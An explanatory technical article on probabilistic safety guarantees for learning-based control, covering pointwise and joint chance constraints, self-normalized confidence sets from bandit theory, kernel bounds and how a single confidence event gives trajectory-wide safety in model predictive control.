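# Chance constraints and probabilistic safety guarantees for learning-based control with self-normalized confidence sets

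## What does it mean for a learned controller to be safe with high probability?

Learning-based control is the branch of control engineering in which a controller uses measured data to make up for what its designers do not know about the machine it controls, such as a drone, car, robot arm or chemical reactor. A computer reads the machine's state (position and speed, say) at regular intervals and sets its inputs, such as motor torques or valve openings. Classical controllers rely on equations that an engineer wrote beforehand, while learning-based controllers correct those equations with a statistical model or do without them.

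*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that learn a model of the dynamics, the law by which the state moves, from methods that learn the control rule directly, as in reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a cost or reward). Controllers with self-normalized confidence sets learn a model, bound its error statistically, and accept only plans that would be safe under every model within that bound. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review, puts methods that merely encourage safety, for example by penalizing dangerous actions, at Level I of its safety scale. Methods that certify a learned controller typically reach Level II or III. Probabilistic certificates can mean quite different things, depending on what the probability refers to.

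### The system, the planner and the learned model

Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The state xₜ and the input uₜ are lists of numbers, and the next state follows from them:

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ, uₜ) + g(xₜ, uₜ) + wₜ

The function h is the known model, usually from physics, and g is the unknown part, which the controller has to learn. The last term, wₜ, is process noise, a new random disturbance at every step. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm, where h contains the equations of the arm's geometry and g accounts for errors in the assumed moments of inertia and centres of mass. The state must stay in a permitted set X and the input in a permitted set U. For a car, X could be the lane and U the physical limits on acceleration and steering.

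If the controller can measure the state exactly, each step yields one data point about g. Subtracting the known model from the observed next state leaves

yₜ = xₜ₊₁ − h(xₜ, uₜ) = g(xₜ, uₜ) + wₜ

so the controller only ever sees g with noise on top. A common assumption is that the noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that it averages zero and has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with a stated scale σ.

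At each step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to search for a sequence of inputs over a finite horizon, perhaps the next 20 steps, that minimizes a cost function while keeping the predicted states within X. It applies only the first input, measures the new state and repeats the search. The horizon is usually much shorter than the task, so a plan that is safe for 20 steps may lead to a state from which no safe plan exists. Schemes with safety guarantees therefore often require every plan to end in a terminal safe set, where a known backup controller can keep the system within X.

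To learn g, many of these controllers use Gaussian process regression. It starts from a kernel k(z, z′), a function that sets how closely the values of g at two state-input pairs z and z′ should resemble each other. With the popular squared-exponential kernel, the resemblance fades smoothly with distance. After n data points with noise variance λ², the regression gives a mean and a variance at any z:

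μₙ(z) = kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λ²I)⁻¹ yₙ

σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(z)

Here yₙ stacks the measured values, Kₙ holds the kernel values between all pairs of data points, and kₙ(z) holds those between z and each data point. The mean is a weighted sum of past measurements and serves as the estimate of g. The variance starts at k(z, z) and falls near data. For example, if k(z, z) = 1 and λ = 0.1, a single measurement lowers σₙ from 1 to about 0.1 at the measured point and leaves it close to 1 far away. The variance does not depend on the measured values, so with a fixed kernel a surprising measurement shifts the estimate without widening the band μₙ ± βσₙ around it. Whether this band contains g depends on the factor β, and a self-normalized bound is one way to choose β.

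### An error that stays and noise that changes

Errors in predicting the next state come from model error, which is the difference between the learned model and the true dynamics, and from process noise wₜ. More data reduces only the model error. How the two behave over time matters just as much for safety over a long run. If the model underestimates the weight of a payload at step 1, it will still underestimate it at step 100 unless learning corrects it, and the resulting errors can all push the state in the same direction. Noise takes a new value at each step, so much of it cancels out.

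*On the Problem of Reformulating Systems with Uncertain Dynamics* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) shows that treating a fixed unknown parameter as fresh random noise can understate the uncertainty in a system's state. In its example, a state starts at zero and moves at constant speed θ, where θ is drawn from a standard Gaussian. At time t the state is θt, and its variance is t². If fresh random noise (a Brownian motion) replaces the fixed θ, the variance is only t. At t = 100 the standard deviation is 100 in the first case and 10 in the second, so a designer who treated the model error as noise would leave a tenth of the margin the system needs.

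The problem remains under feedback. In Lew and colleagues' second example, the state grows at an unknown rate θ with mean θ̄ and variance 1, and the controller applies u = −(θ̄ + 1)x. The state decays to zero if fresh noise replaces the fixed error, but with a fixed θ it grows without limit whenever θ exceeds its mean by more than 1, which happens for about 16% of draws. Lew and colleagues identify four earlier papers on learning-based control that made this substitution and conclude that their stability and safety guarantees need not hold for a system with fixed unknown parameters. They leave open whether the substitution is sometimes conservative, given that Brownian motion is far more jagged than anything a fixed parameter can produce.

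Many MPC schemes use a related shortcut. They predict several steps ahead by repeating a one-step Gaussian process prediction, as if the error at each step were independent of the others. Scampicchio and colleagues point out that this neglects correlations between states further apart in the trajectory, which exist because the same g acts on all of them.

### Chance constraints, step by step or all together

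A chance constraint is a condition that must hold with at least a stated probability. The idea came from work in the 1950s by Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds on a plan for Standard Oil of New Jersey to make, store and distribute heating oil. Demand for the oil depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that the first version treated the problem as a game against nature, and that the "clairvoyant malevolence" this attributed to nature described weather poorly. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some weather would create more demand than it could supply, and had already done so several times. The planners therefore needed a rule that would hold almost all the time. Charnes and Cooper set out the general method in 1959 in *Chance-Constrained Programming*.

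Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, call such constraints a compromise with the stricter demand that a condition hold for every possible outcome, which may cost too much or be impossible. The 1972 paper already separated individual chance constraints, one for each condition in a system, from a joint chance constraint on all of them. In control the same choice arises over time. A pointwise chance constraint is

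P(xₜ ∈ X) ≥ 1 − δ, for every t

and a joint chance constraint is

P(xₜ ∈ X for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

The two lines differ only in where "for every t" appears. The pointwise version allows a failure probability of up to δ at each time step, while the joint version limits the probability of any failure during the whole run to δ.

If a violation occurs at each step with probability δ = 1%, independently of the other steps, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of no violations falls to about 1 in 23,000, even though the pointwise constraint holds at every step.

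Independence is an assumption here. Without it, a pointwise constraint that allows a 1% violation rate at each step is compatible with anything from a 1% to a 100% chance of at least one violation in 100 steps. If all the violations fall in the same 1% of runs, the chance is 1%. If every run contains exactly one violation, at a random step, then every run fails while each step keeps its 1% rate. Fixed model error tends to concentrate violations in the same runs, because a model that is badly wrong once will often be wrong again, while fresh noise tends to spread them across runs.

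The joint version is clearly the right one for collisions. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), on robot motion planning, counts a trajectory as unsafe from its first collision, and later collisions add no further risk. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) criticizes many earlier planners for constraining each planned position separately, which does not bound the probability of a collision anywhere along the trajectory. Not every limit is of this kind. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a crashed aircraft with a building that reaches 26 °C in summer instead of 23 °C. The building can cool down again, and the share of uncomfortable hours is a sensible measure for its occupants.

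Pointwise constraints are still common. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) uses the same split into known model, learned part and noise, and requires the state to lie in X with a chosen probability at each step. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), on batch processes in the chemical industry, also sets its violation probability per time step, and turns selected constraints into penalties in the objective. Pointwise constraints are attractive because, for a linear limit and a Gaussian prediction, they reduce to an explicit formula in the mean and variance that an optimizer can evaluate quickly while the plant is running.

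A joint constraint has no such shortcut, because it concerns the whole path. The best action may depend on whether a violation has already happened, which the current state alone does not show. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) follows earlier work in adding a memory variable that starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 at the first violation. Its expected value at step t is the probability that no violation has happened so far. An older method divides the allowed violation probability among the steps, so that 1% over 100 steps becomes 0.01% per step. This is valid however the violations depend on one another, but it can be very cautious, and the number of steps must be known in advance.

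Even a joint constraint permits some behaviour that few people would call safe. Schmid and colleagues describe a choice between a zero-cost action that always fails and an action that costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25%, the policy with the lowest average cost chooses each action with equal probability, so half the time it takes the action that always fails. Their simulated delivery robot, which had to reach its target safely with probability 60%, sometimes abandoned the delivery to reduce cost. This happens because the objective averages cost over safe and failed runs together, so they propose counting only the cost of the safe runs.

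### Safety for the whole run, short of certainty

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, turn the joint constraint into a definition of safety. A system that starts in a known safe region is δ-safe under a controller if

P(xₜ ∈ X and uₜ ∈ U for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee does not depend on how long the system runs. With δ = 5%, the chance of any violation during the run is at most 5%, whether the run lasts a minute or a year.

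This is possible in their setting because the system's motion is deterministic, with no wₜ, and noise enters only through the observations from which the controller learns g. The probability is therefore over the data sets that the controller might collect. For most of them, the band around the learned model contains g wherever the planner relies on it, so every plan that is safe across the band is safe in reality. For the remaining few, the band misses g and the controller may fail. Because g is a single fixed function, one bound can cover all times at once, and its failure probability does not add up over time steps.

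In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) keep the process noise and require the same kind of safety. The unknown part of their dynamics contains parameters, such as a payload's mass, that stay fixed for a whole episode. One joint constraint covers all limits at all times as well as arrival at the goal. They argue that pointwise constraints work especially poorly when the length of a task isn't known in advance. Their noise is sub-Gaussian and also bounded. The bound matters because if unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, keeps entering at full strength, every step has some minimum chance of a jump out of a bounded X, and over unlimited time such a jump is almost certain. Cordiano and colleagues show that bounded noise is not strictly necessary, since some systems have disturbances that fade as the state settles.

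Setting δ to zero would mean absolute safety. One way to achieve this is to stay in the region where the backup controller works, which Koller and colleagues accept would satisfy every constraint, if trivially. Outside that region, they say, no design can in general guarantee the constraints without additional assumptions, because the observations are noisy. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, and consider two candidates for g, one under which a plan keeps the car on the road and one under which it does not. Any data that the first could produce, the second could also produce with larger noise values. Further measurements make the second candidate less plausible but never rule it out. After 100 measurements at a single point with σ = 0.1, the average has a standard error of 0.01, and the true value still lies more than 0.03 from the average about 0.3% of the time.

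If the noise has a hard limit, however, one measurement can rule out a model permanently. Robust versions of learning-based MPC rely on such limits. Scampicchio and colleagues note that this assumption can be restrictive and that planning for the worst case can make a controller overly cautious. The guarantee also depends on the noise staying within the assumed limit.

A controller measures g at finitely many points but must act at others. Even noiseless measurements would not constrain an arbitrary function at those other points. Koller and colleagues therefore assume that g has limited complexity, as measured in the function space of the chosen kernel. Under this assumption, a finite set of noisy measurements can bound g over the whole operating region.

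## How does a self-normalized confidence set bound the error of a learned model?

A self-normalized confidence set is a region of candidate models, computed from the controller's own data, that contains the true model at every time step with probability at least 1 − δ. Most of the theory comes from work on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward for that action only. A controller that learns g has much the same statistical problem, because it measures g with noise and only at the states and inputs it passes through. The most widely used bound comes from *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011), which used it to shrink the confidence sets of earlier bandit algorithms.

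### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that nobody used earlier results to choose the measurement points or decide when to stop measuring. Closed-loop data violate this assumption because later data points depend on earlier noise. The state at step t + 1 contains the noise wₜ, and the controller uses that state to choose its next input.

Suppose a robot tests an unfamiliar patch of floor where g is 0 and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the first reading is −1, the robot treats the patch as dangerous and never returns. If it is +1, the robot takes a second reading. The average reading is then −1 in half of all runs, 0 in a quarter and +1 in a quarter, so its mean is −0.25 even though each reading is unbiased. The sum of the noise values, however, is −1, 0 or 2 with the same probabilities, so its mean is zero. Abbasi-Yadkori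 and colleagues therefore work with sums of noise. They also name three earlier papers, published between 2000 and 2010, that made errors by overlooking how the number of readings can depend on earlier noise.

A separate problem is that an interval that holds with probability 95% at each step has the same weakness as a pointwise chance constraint. Over unlimited time, an interval that extends a fixed number of standard errors will almost certainly miss the true value at some step. One valid remedy is to allow a failure probability of δ/t² at step t, since these probabilities sum to less than δ from the second step on, but this makes the interval wider than necessary.

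### Bounding the accumulated noise

Suppose that g has a single output and is linear in known features:

g(x, u) = θᵀφ(x, u)

Here φ(x, u) is a list of d known functions of the state and input, and θ is a list of d unknown numbers. For a car's acceleration, the features might include the square of the speed, with the drag coefficient as the unknown number. With φₖ short for φ(xₖ, uₖ), each measurement is yₖ = θᵀφₖ + wₖ. Two quantities summarize the first t data points:

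Wₜ = w₀φ₀ + w₁φ₁ + … + wₜ₋₁φₜ₋₁

Vₜ = λI + φ₀φ₀ᵀ + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + φₜ₋₁φₜ₋₁ᵀ

Wₜ is the accumulated noise, which the controller cannot observe. The matrix Vₜ, which the controller can compute, measures how much data there is in each direction of feature space. The positive constant λ has the same role as λ² in the Gaussian process formulas for μₙ and σₙ.

The noise is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, given everything that happened before it. Precisely, for every number s,

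E[exp(s wₜ) | past] ≤ exp(s²σ²/2)

where the past includes φₜ. The proof by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, begins with an arbitrary fixed vector v and the quantity

Mₜ(v) = exp( vᵀWₜ/σ − ½ [(vᵀφ₀)² + … + (vᵀφₜ₋₁)²] )

Mₜ(v) starts at 1. Step t multiplies it by exp(wₜ vᵀφₜ/σ − ½(vᵀφₜ)²), and the sub-Gaussian condition with s = vᵀφₜ/σ implies that this factor averages at most 1. Mₜ(v) is therefore a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. It resembles the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the noise will push in the direction v. The controller sets the stakes by choosing φₜ. It may use all past data, but it must choose before wₜ occurs, so no strategy can make the gambler's expected wealth grow.

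The most revealing v is the one that lines up with the noise that actually accumulates, but nobody knows it in advance. The gambler can instead spread the initial stake over all vectors at once, with weights from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance I/λ. Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund introduced this method of mixtures in 1970 to study Brownian motion. An average of supermartingales with fixed weights is again a supermartingale, and for Gaussian weights the integral has a closed form:

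Mₜ = (det(λI) / det(Vₜ))^½ · exp( WₜᵀVₜ⁻¹Wₜ / (2σ²) )

Ville's inequality completes the proof. A nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. A gambler without an edge who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20, however long the game lasts. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, state the argument in this form, while the 2011 proof stops the process at the first violation and bounds its expected value there. Taking logarithms of Mₜ ≤ 1/δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

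√(WₜᵀVₜ⁻¹Wₜ) ≤ σ √(2 log( det(Vₜ)^½ / (det(λI)^½ δ) )), for every t

With a single feature, the left side is |w₀φ₀ + … + wₜ₋₁φₜ₋₁| divided by √(λ + φ₀² + … + φₜ₋₁²). The same feature values appear in the numerator and the denominator, hence the name "self-normalized". The right side can be computed from the data, and the controller's strategy affects it only through Vₜ.

If λ were zero, the left side would stay the same when an engineer switched from metres to millimetres. *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that with two or more features, no useful bound that is also independent of units holds in general. With one feature, such a bound exists and grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. In most applications, the designer therefore has to choose a scale through λ.

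### An ellipsoid of models

Ridge regression estimates θ by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty λ‖θ‖², which gives

θ̂ₜ = Vₜ⁻¹(φ₀y₀ + … + φₜ₋₁yₜ₋₁)

Inserting yₖ = θᵀφₖ + wₖ splits the error into two parts:

θ̂ₜ − θ = Vₜ⁻¹Wₜ − λVₜ⁻¹θ

The first part comes from noise and the second from the penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero. The self-normalized bound limits the noise part. For the other part, the designer must supply a number S with ‖θ‖ ≤ S. Together they give

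√((θ − θ̂ₜ)ᵀ Vₜ (θ − θ̂ₜ)) ≤ βₜ

βₜ = σ √(2 log( det(Vₜ)^½ / (det(λI)^½ δ) )) + √λ S

The vectors θ that satisfy the inequality form the confidence set, an ellipsoid around θ̂ₜ that is narrower in directions with more data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ lies in the confidence set at every time step. This is the confidence event E.

A planner needs to know how wrong a prediction can be at a particular state and input. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts the ellipsoid into such a bound. On the event E,

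|g(x, u) − θ̂ₜᵀφ(x, u)| ≤ βₜ √(φ(x, u)ᵀ Vₜ⁻¹ φ(x, u))

The square root is the length of φ(x, u) in the V⁻¹ norm, often written ‖φ(x, u)‖ with V⁻¹ as a subscript. The inequality holds for all states and inputs at once, including those the planner chooses based on the data. Without this property, an optimizer could select exactly the inputs where the model predicts a better outcome than the real system would produce.

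The width of the error bound depends strongly on where the data lie. Suppose there are two features, λ = 0.01, and 100 data points that all equal (1, 0). The V⁻¹ norm is then about 0.1 for (1, 0) and 10 for (0, 1), so the bound is a hundred times wider in the direction without data. In that direction the bound is at least 10 · √0.01 · S = S, which is no better than the designer's initial assumption, and more data along (1, 0) would not reduce it.

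Meanwhile β grows slowly. Each new data point multiplies det(Vₜ) by 1 + φₜᵀVₜ⁻¹φₜ, which is close to 1 when earlier data already cover that direction. If no feature vector is longer than L, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that

βₜ ≤ σ √(d log((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ S

so β grows at most like the square root of log t. If the data keep covering a direction, the V⁻¹ norm in that direction falls roughly like 1/√t, and the error bound tends to zero.

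Updating the determinant with the multiplication rule also takes little computation. A bandit algorithm can wait until the determinant has grown by a constant factor before it recomputes its choice. In one experiment by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, waiting cut computation by a factor of about 350 with similar performance.

### An example with one unknown number

Consider a system with one state and one unknown coefficient:

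x⁺ = ax + u + w

Here x⁺ is the next state, and the noise w has mean zero and satisfies |w| ≤ 0.05. Zero-mean noise confined to an interval of length 2σ is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, so σ = 0.05. The effect of u is known, so h = u and g = ax. The only feature is x, and each measurement is y = x⁺ − u. The designer knows that |a| ≤ 1.5, so S = 1.5, and chooses λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

After some driving around, the squares of the visited states add up to 4. Then V = 4.01, and

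β = 0.05 · √(2 log(√(4.01/0.01) / 0.05)) + √0.01 · 1.5 ≈ 0.173 + 0.150 = 0.323

Dividing by √4.01 ≈ 2.002 gives the interval

a = â ± 0.161

where â is the ridge estimate. The prediction error at state x is at most 0.161|x|, which is 0.161 at x = 1 and zero at x = 0, where a has no influence.

The textbook 95% interval would be â ± 0.049 if the states were fixed in advance, the noise were Gaussian with standard deviation 0.05, and the interval had to hold only once. The self-normalized interval is about three times as wide. Its noise term contributes 0.086 and its penalty term 0.075, so the choice of λ has a large effect. With λ = 1 the interval would be ±0.73, and with λ = 0.0001 it would be ±0.109. A much smaller λ would widen the interval again, because the logarithm grows as λ shrinks. The designer must choose λ before seeing the data, since the proof requires fixed weights in the Gaussian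 mixture.

Reducing the failure probability δ from 5% to 0.01% widens the interval only from ±0.161 to ±0.198, because the width depends on δ through a logarithm. With a hundred times as much data (a sum of squares of 400), β rises to 0.354, but the interval shrinks to ±0.018.

An older bound, published in 2008 by Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade, would be useless here. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues quote it with a factor of 128 under the square root. If the example's data came from 100 steps, β would be about 4.2 and the interval would be ±2.1, which is wider than the range the designer assumed at the start.

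The calculation uses only the noise scale, so it would be the same for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05. Because the noise in the example also has a hard limit, a single measurement at x = 1 would confine a to within ±0.05 with certainty, while one at x = 0.1 would confine it only to within ±0.5. When the data consist of many small states and the noise seldom comes near its limit, statistical averaging bounds a more tightly than the hard limit does. A designer who trusts the limit can use the overlap of the confidence set and the set of values the limit allows.

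### Several outputs

Most machines have several state coordinates, each with its own unknown function. The usual approach builds a separate confidence set for each of the n coordinates, with failure probability δ/n. The event E then means that all n sets contain the truth at all times. Splitting δ this way is valid however the failures depend on one another, as is splitting it among time steps. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also split δ to cover all the actions in a bandit problem.

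If the outputs use the same features, they also have the same Vₜ, and only β changes. With six outputs and otherwise the same numbers, the interval in the example would widen from ±0.161 to ±0.173. The shares of δ can be unequal as long as they add up to δ, so a designer can give a larger share to an output for which a wide interval would do more harm.

### From parameters to functions

A short list of features may not be enough to describe g. A kernel replaces it with an implicit list that can be infinitely long, and the corresponding function space is called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The RKHS norm of g replaces the size of θ, and the designer must supply a bound B on this norm in place of S. B limits how sharply g can vary. For example, with the squared-exponential kernel scaled so that k(z, z) = 1, the values of g at two points a tenth of a length scale apart can differ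 by at most about 0.1B. An unsuitable kernel or too small a B would invalidate the guarantee.

The kernel version that control papers most often cite is by Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all state-input pairs z and all n,

|g(z) − μₙ(z)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(z)

βₙ = B + σ √(2(γₙ + 1 + log(1/δ)))

Here μₙ and σₙ are the Gaussian process mean and standard deviation, computed with a regularization constant just above 1 in place of λ². The bound determines how wide the band μₙ ± βσₙ must be. The formulas come from Gaussian processes, but g is a fixed function and the probability is over the noise.

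The term γₙ is the maximum information gain, the most that n measurements could reveal about g under the Gaussian process model:

γₙ = max ½ log det(I + Kₙ/λ²)

where the maximum runs over all possible choices of n measurement points. It takes over the part of the determinant in the linear bound. With λ = 1, a hundred measurements at a single point yield a gain of ½ log 101, or about 2.3. A hundred measurements so far apart that they are unrelated yield 50 log 2, or about 34.7. For the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, γₙ grows no faster than a constant times (log n)^(d+1). For the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, the known bounds grow like a power of n.

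The link to information gain came from Srinivas and colleagues, in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009). Their factor for functions with bounded RKHS norm was

βₙ = √(2B² + 300 γₙ log³((n + 1)/δ))

and it required noise with a known hard limit. Chowdhury and Gopalan extended the result to sub-Gaussian noise and removed the cubed logarithm, which narrows the band by a factor of roughly (log n)^(3/2). The constants matter at least as much in practice. For B = 1, noise limited to ±1, γₙ = 10, about 100 measurements and δ = 0.05, the older factor is about 1,150 and the newer one about 6.3. In simulated bandit problems with 30,000 rounds, the narrower band led to markedly better choices, although on real temperature-sensor data the two did equally well. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017), which extends the 2011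 bound to kernels in parallel work, also describes the older result as quite loose.

Chowdhury and Gopalan thought that the original mixture argument would break down with infinitely many features, and used a more complicated double mixture. Whitehouse and colleagues show that the simpler argument does carry over: they apply it to finitely many features and let their number grow. Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis already contained essentially the same result, but the literature on kernel bandits had largely overlooked it. Combined with ridge regression, it gives a factor for any fixed λ in the Gaussian process formulas:

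βₙ = B + (σ/λ) √(log det(I + Kₙ/λ²) + 2 log(1/δ))

For the kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, with λ² = 0.01 and B = 1.5, this reproduces the ±0.161 of the example.

This factor depends on the data collected, while γₙ reflects the most informative data that could have been collected. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that controllers should use such data-dependent factors, since a controller builds its confidence set after it has the data. For a hundred measurements at one point, with λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the data-dependent factor is B + 3.3σ. If the operating region contains a hundred points that are uncorrelated under the kernel, the version with γₙ is at least B + 8.8σ. The version with γₙ may also be hard to evaluate, because many published bounds on γₙ give only its growth rate.

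Fiedler and colleagues report that control engineers had commonly avoided both problems by setting β to a constant. Their examples include a 2018 paper by Koller and colleagues and several by Felix Berkenkamp and co-authors. A constant may work well in practice, but the proof no longer applies, so the probability of 1 − δ is no longer guaranteed. Fiedler and colleagues developed their bound for learning-based control and tested it in numerical examples. They also give a version without the determinant for data whose inputs do not depend on the noise. Data from a running controller seldom meet this condition, because past noise affects later states.

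### Bounds since 2023

More recent work improves the bound by making better use of the data and by assuming less about the noise. The 2011 proof fixes the weights of the Gaussian mixture before any data arrive. Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures*, let the weights change as data come in, as long as each step's weights depend only on earlier steps. If past data predict the next measurement well, the resulting set can be much smaller. They prove that their error bounds are tighter than those of the 2011 ellipsoid, and their experiments confirm this.

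Their set is the overlap of two ellipsoids, one from the data and one from the assumed limit on ‖θ‖. Computing the exact error bound at an input therefore requires solving a small optimization problem. They also give a closed formula that is slightly looser but faster to evaluate, which would suit a planner that must evaluate the bound at many candidate inputs within a fraction of a second.

Other work replaces the sub-Gaussian scale with the variance of the noise. Suppose that w in the example is zero in 99% of steps and ±0.05 in the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.005, but a designer who knows only the limit has to use σ = 0.05, and even the smallest valid sub-Gaussian scale is about 0.015. Bounds that use the variance are named after Sergei Bernstein, who proved early versions. Ziemann (2024), in *A Vector Bernstein Inequality for Self-Normalized Martingales*, proves one with nearly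 the same form as the 2011 bound. It requires limits on both the noise and the features, and it takes full effect only after enough data have been collected, so a controller would gain little from it at the start of a run, when its model is least accurate.

Many Bernstein-type bounds depend explicitly on the number of features, which makes them useless for kernels with infinitely many features. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (Metelli et al., 2025) gives a bound without this dependence. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas, 2026) obtains much smaller constants without using a mixture over directions. At δ = 0.05 and a regularization constant of 1, the leading factor is about 20 in the first paper's bound and about 2.7 in the second's.

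Martinez-Taboada and colleagues also allow noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian, as long as the tails fall off exponentially. Their explicit formula for such noise covers every step up to a horizon fixed in advance. Their version for runs of unlimited length requires bounded noise and adds a logarithmic factor, but it can estimate the variance from the data. When the standard deviation is close to the sub-Gaussian scale, as it is for Gaussian noise, the 2011 bound is tighter.

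The applications in these newer papers are bandits and regression. Flynn and colleagues tested their sets on hyperparameter tuning, and Martinez-Taboada and colleagues worked out what theirs imply for kernel bandits. Where the new set is still an ellipsoid around the ridge estimate, using it in a controller should only require changing the planner's β.

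## How does a bound on the model become a joint constraint on the whole trajectory?

A controller turns a confidence set into a safety guarantee by accepting only plans that keep the state in X for every model in the set and every disturbance within the noise limit. On the event E, the set contains the true model, so the state never leaves X. A violation at any time can therefore occur only if E fails, which has probability at most δ. Scampicchio and colleagues call this approach robust-in-probability.

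### The proof

At step t the controller knows the state xₜ and has a confidence set Cₜ. For a planned sequence of inputs, Lew and colleagues define the reachable set after k steps as

Rₖ = all states that the plan can reach from xₜ in k steps, with one θ from Cₜ and any allowed noise values

In this definition, each candidate model keeps the same θ for the whole plan, while the noise can change at every step. The planner accepts the inputs only if they lie in U and the sets R₁, R₂ and so on all lie in X. It may also use larger sets that contain these, which are usually easier to compute.

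Now suppose that E occurs. The true θ lies in Cₜ, so the real next state lies in R₁ and hence in X. The controller measures that state, updates its confidence set and plans again. Since E covers the updated set too, the same reasoning applies at the next step and at every later one, provided that the controller always finds an acceptable plan. So P(no violation | E) = 1, and

P(no violation) = P(no violation | E) P(E) + P(no violation | not E) P(not E) ≥ P(E) ≥ 1 − δ

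The inequality drops the term for "not E" and therefore counts every run in which E fails as a violation. Some of those runs would be safe, so the true failure probability may be well below δ.

Many planners build the tube one step at a time. In the method of Koller and colleagues, if an ellipsoid contains the current state, then a formula gives a second ellipsoid that contains the next state. Every step is valid whenever the same event E occurs, so chaining steps together adds no failure probability. If each step had its own failure probability δ instead, a 20-step plan could fail with probability as high as 20δ. The bound on g applies only inside the operating region X, so each ellipsoid must also lie in X before the planner can compute the next one from it.

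### Spending δ once

The controller allocates the entire failure probability δ to the event that a confidence set ever fails to contain the true model. It does not have to divide δ among time steps, replanned trajectories or constraints, so δ can be set without knowing the length of the task in advance.

Other conclusions that follow from E share the same δ. Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, prove that their controller always finds a plan, satisfies its constraints at all times and brings its planned trajectory to the target. All three results hold jointly with one chosen probability because each is guaranteed whenever the error bound holds. If the proofs relied on separate events, their failure probabilities would add up.

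The designer still has to divide δ within E. After the usual split among the state coordinates, Lew and colleagues halve each share, with one half covering unlucky noise and the other covering the starting assumption about θ. In their method, this assumption comes from a neural network trained on data from similar systems. The training gives a region that should contain a new system's true parameters with high probability, and this region replaces the fixed limit S on ‖θ‖. With six coordinates and δ = 5%, each half is about 0.42%. Using such a small value widens the confidence set only slightly, because its width depends weakly on δ.

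### What the confidence set has to cover

The proof uses two properties of the confidence set. It must hold at all times at once, and it must hold at inputs that the controller chooses after seeing the data. In the bound that Dubied and colleagues use, both properties appear inside the probability:

P( |g(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ βₙσₙ(x) for all x and all n ) ≥ 1 − δ

Moving either "for all" outside the bracket would weaken the statement, much as it does for chance constraints.

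If a bound holds with 95% probability at each state-input pair separately and the planner compares 1,000 pairs, the bound may fail at 50 of them on average. Since an optimizer favours pairs that look better under the model than they really are, the chance that the bound fails at the chosen pair can be much larger than 5%.

Fixing a finite list of points in advance does not help either, because the real trajectory will almost never pass through exactly those points. Koller and colleagues state their basic assumption for a finite number of points at each model update, enough for the states along one plan. But the states the system visits depend on the unknown g and on inputs the controller chose using its data, so nobody can write the list beforehand. Their proof relies on a stronger kernel bound that covers all states and inputs at once. A planner that can check only finitely many points can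 instead use the smoothness of g. If g cannot change faster than a known rate, a bound on a fine grid extends to the points in between, with some added width.

A bound for a fixed sample size is also not enough. Suppose it holds with 95% probability after n measurements, for any n fixed in advance. A controller that updates its model 20 times relies on 20 such bounds, and their 5% failure probabilities could add up to 100%. The controller might also explore until its estimate looks good and then begin its task. The sample size then depends on the data, so a bound for a size fixed in advance no longer applies. A bound that holds for all n at once covers every update, even when n depends on the data.

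A controller that collects its data beforehand and never updates the model needs only one confidence set, which must hold for all states but only at one fixed sample size. Dubied and colleagues describe such a version of their controller alongside the one that keeps learning.

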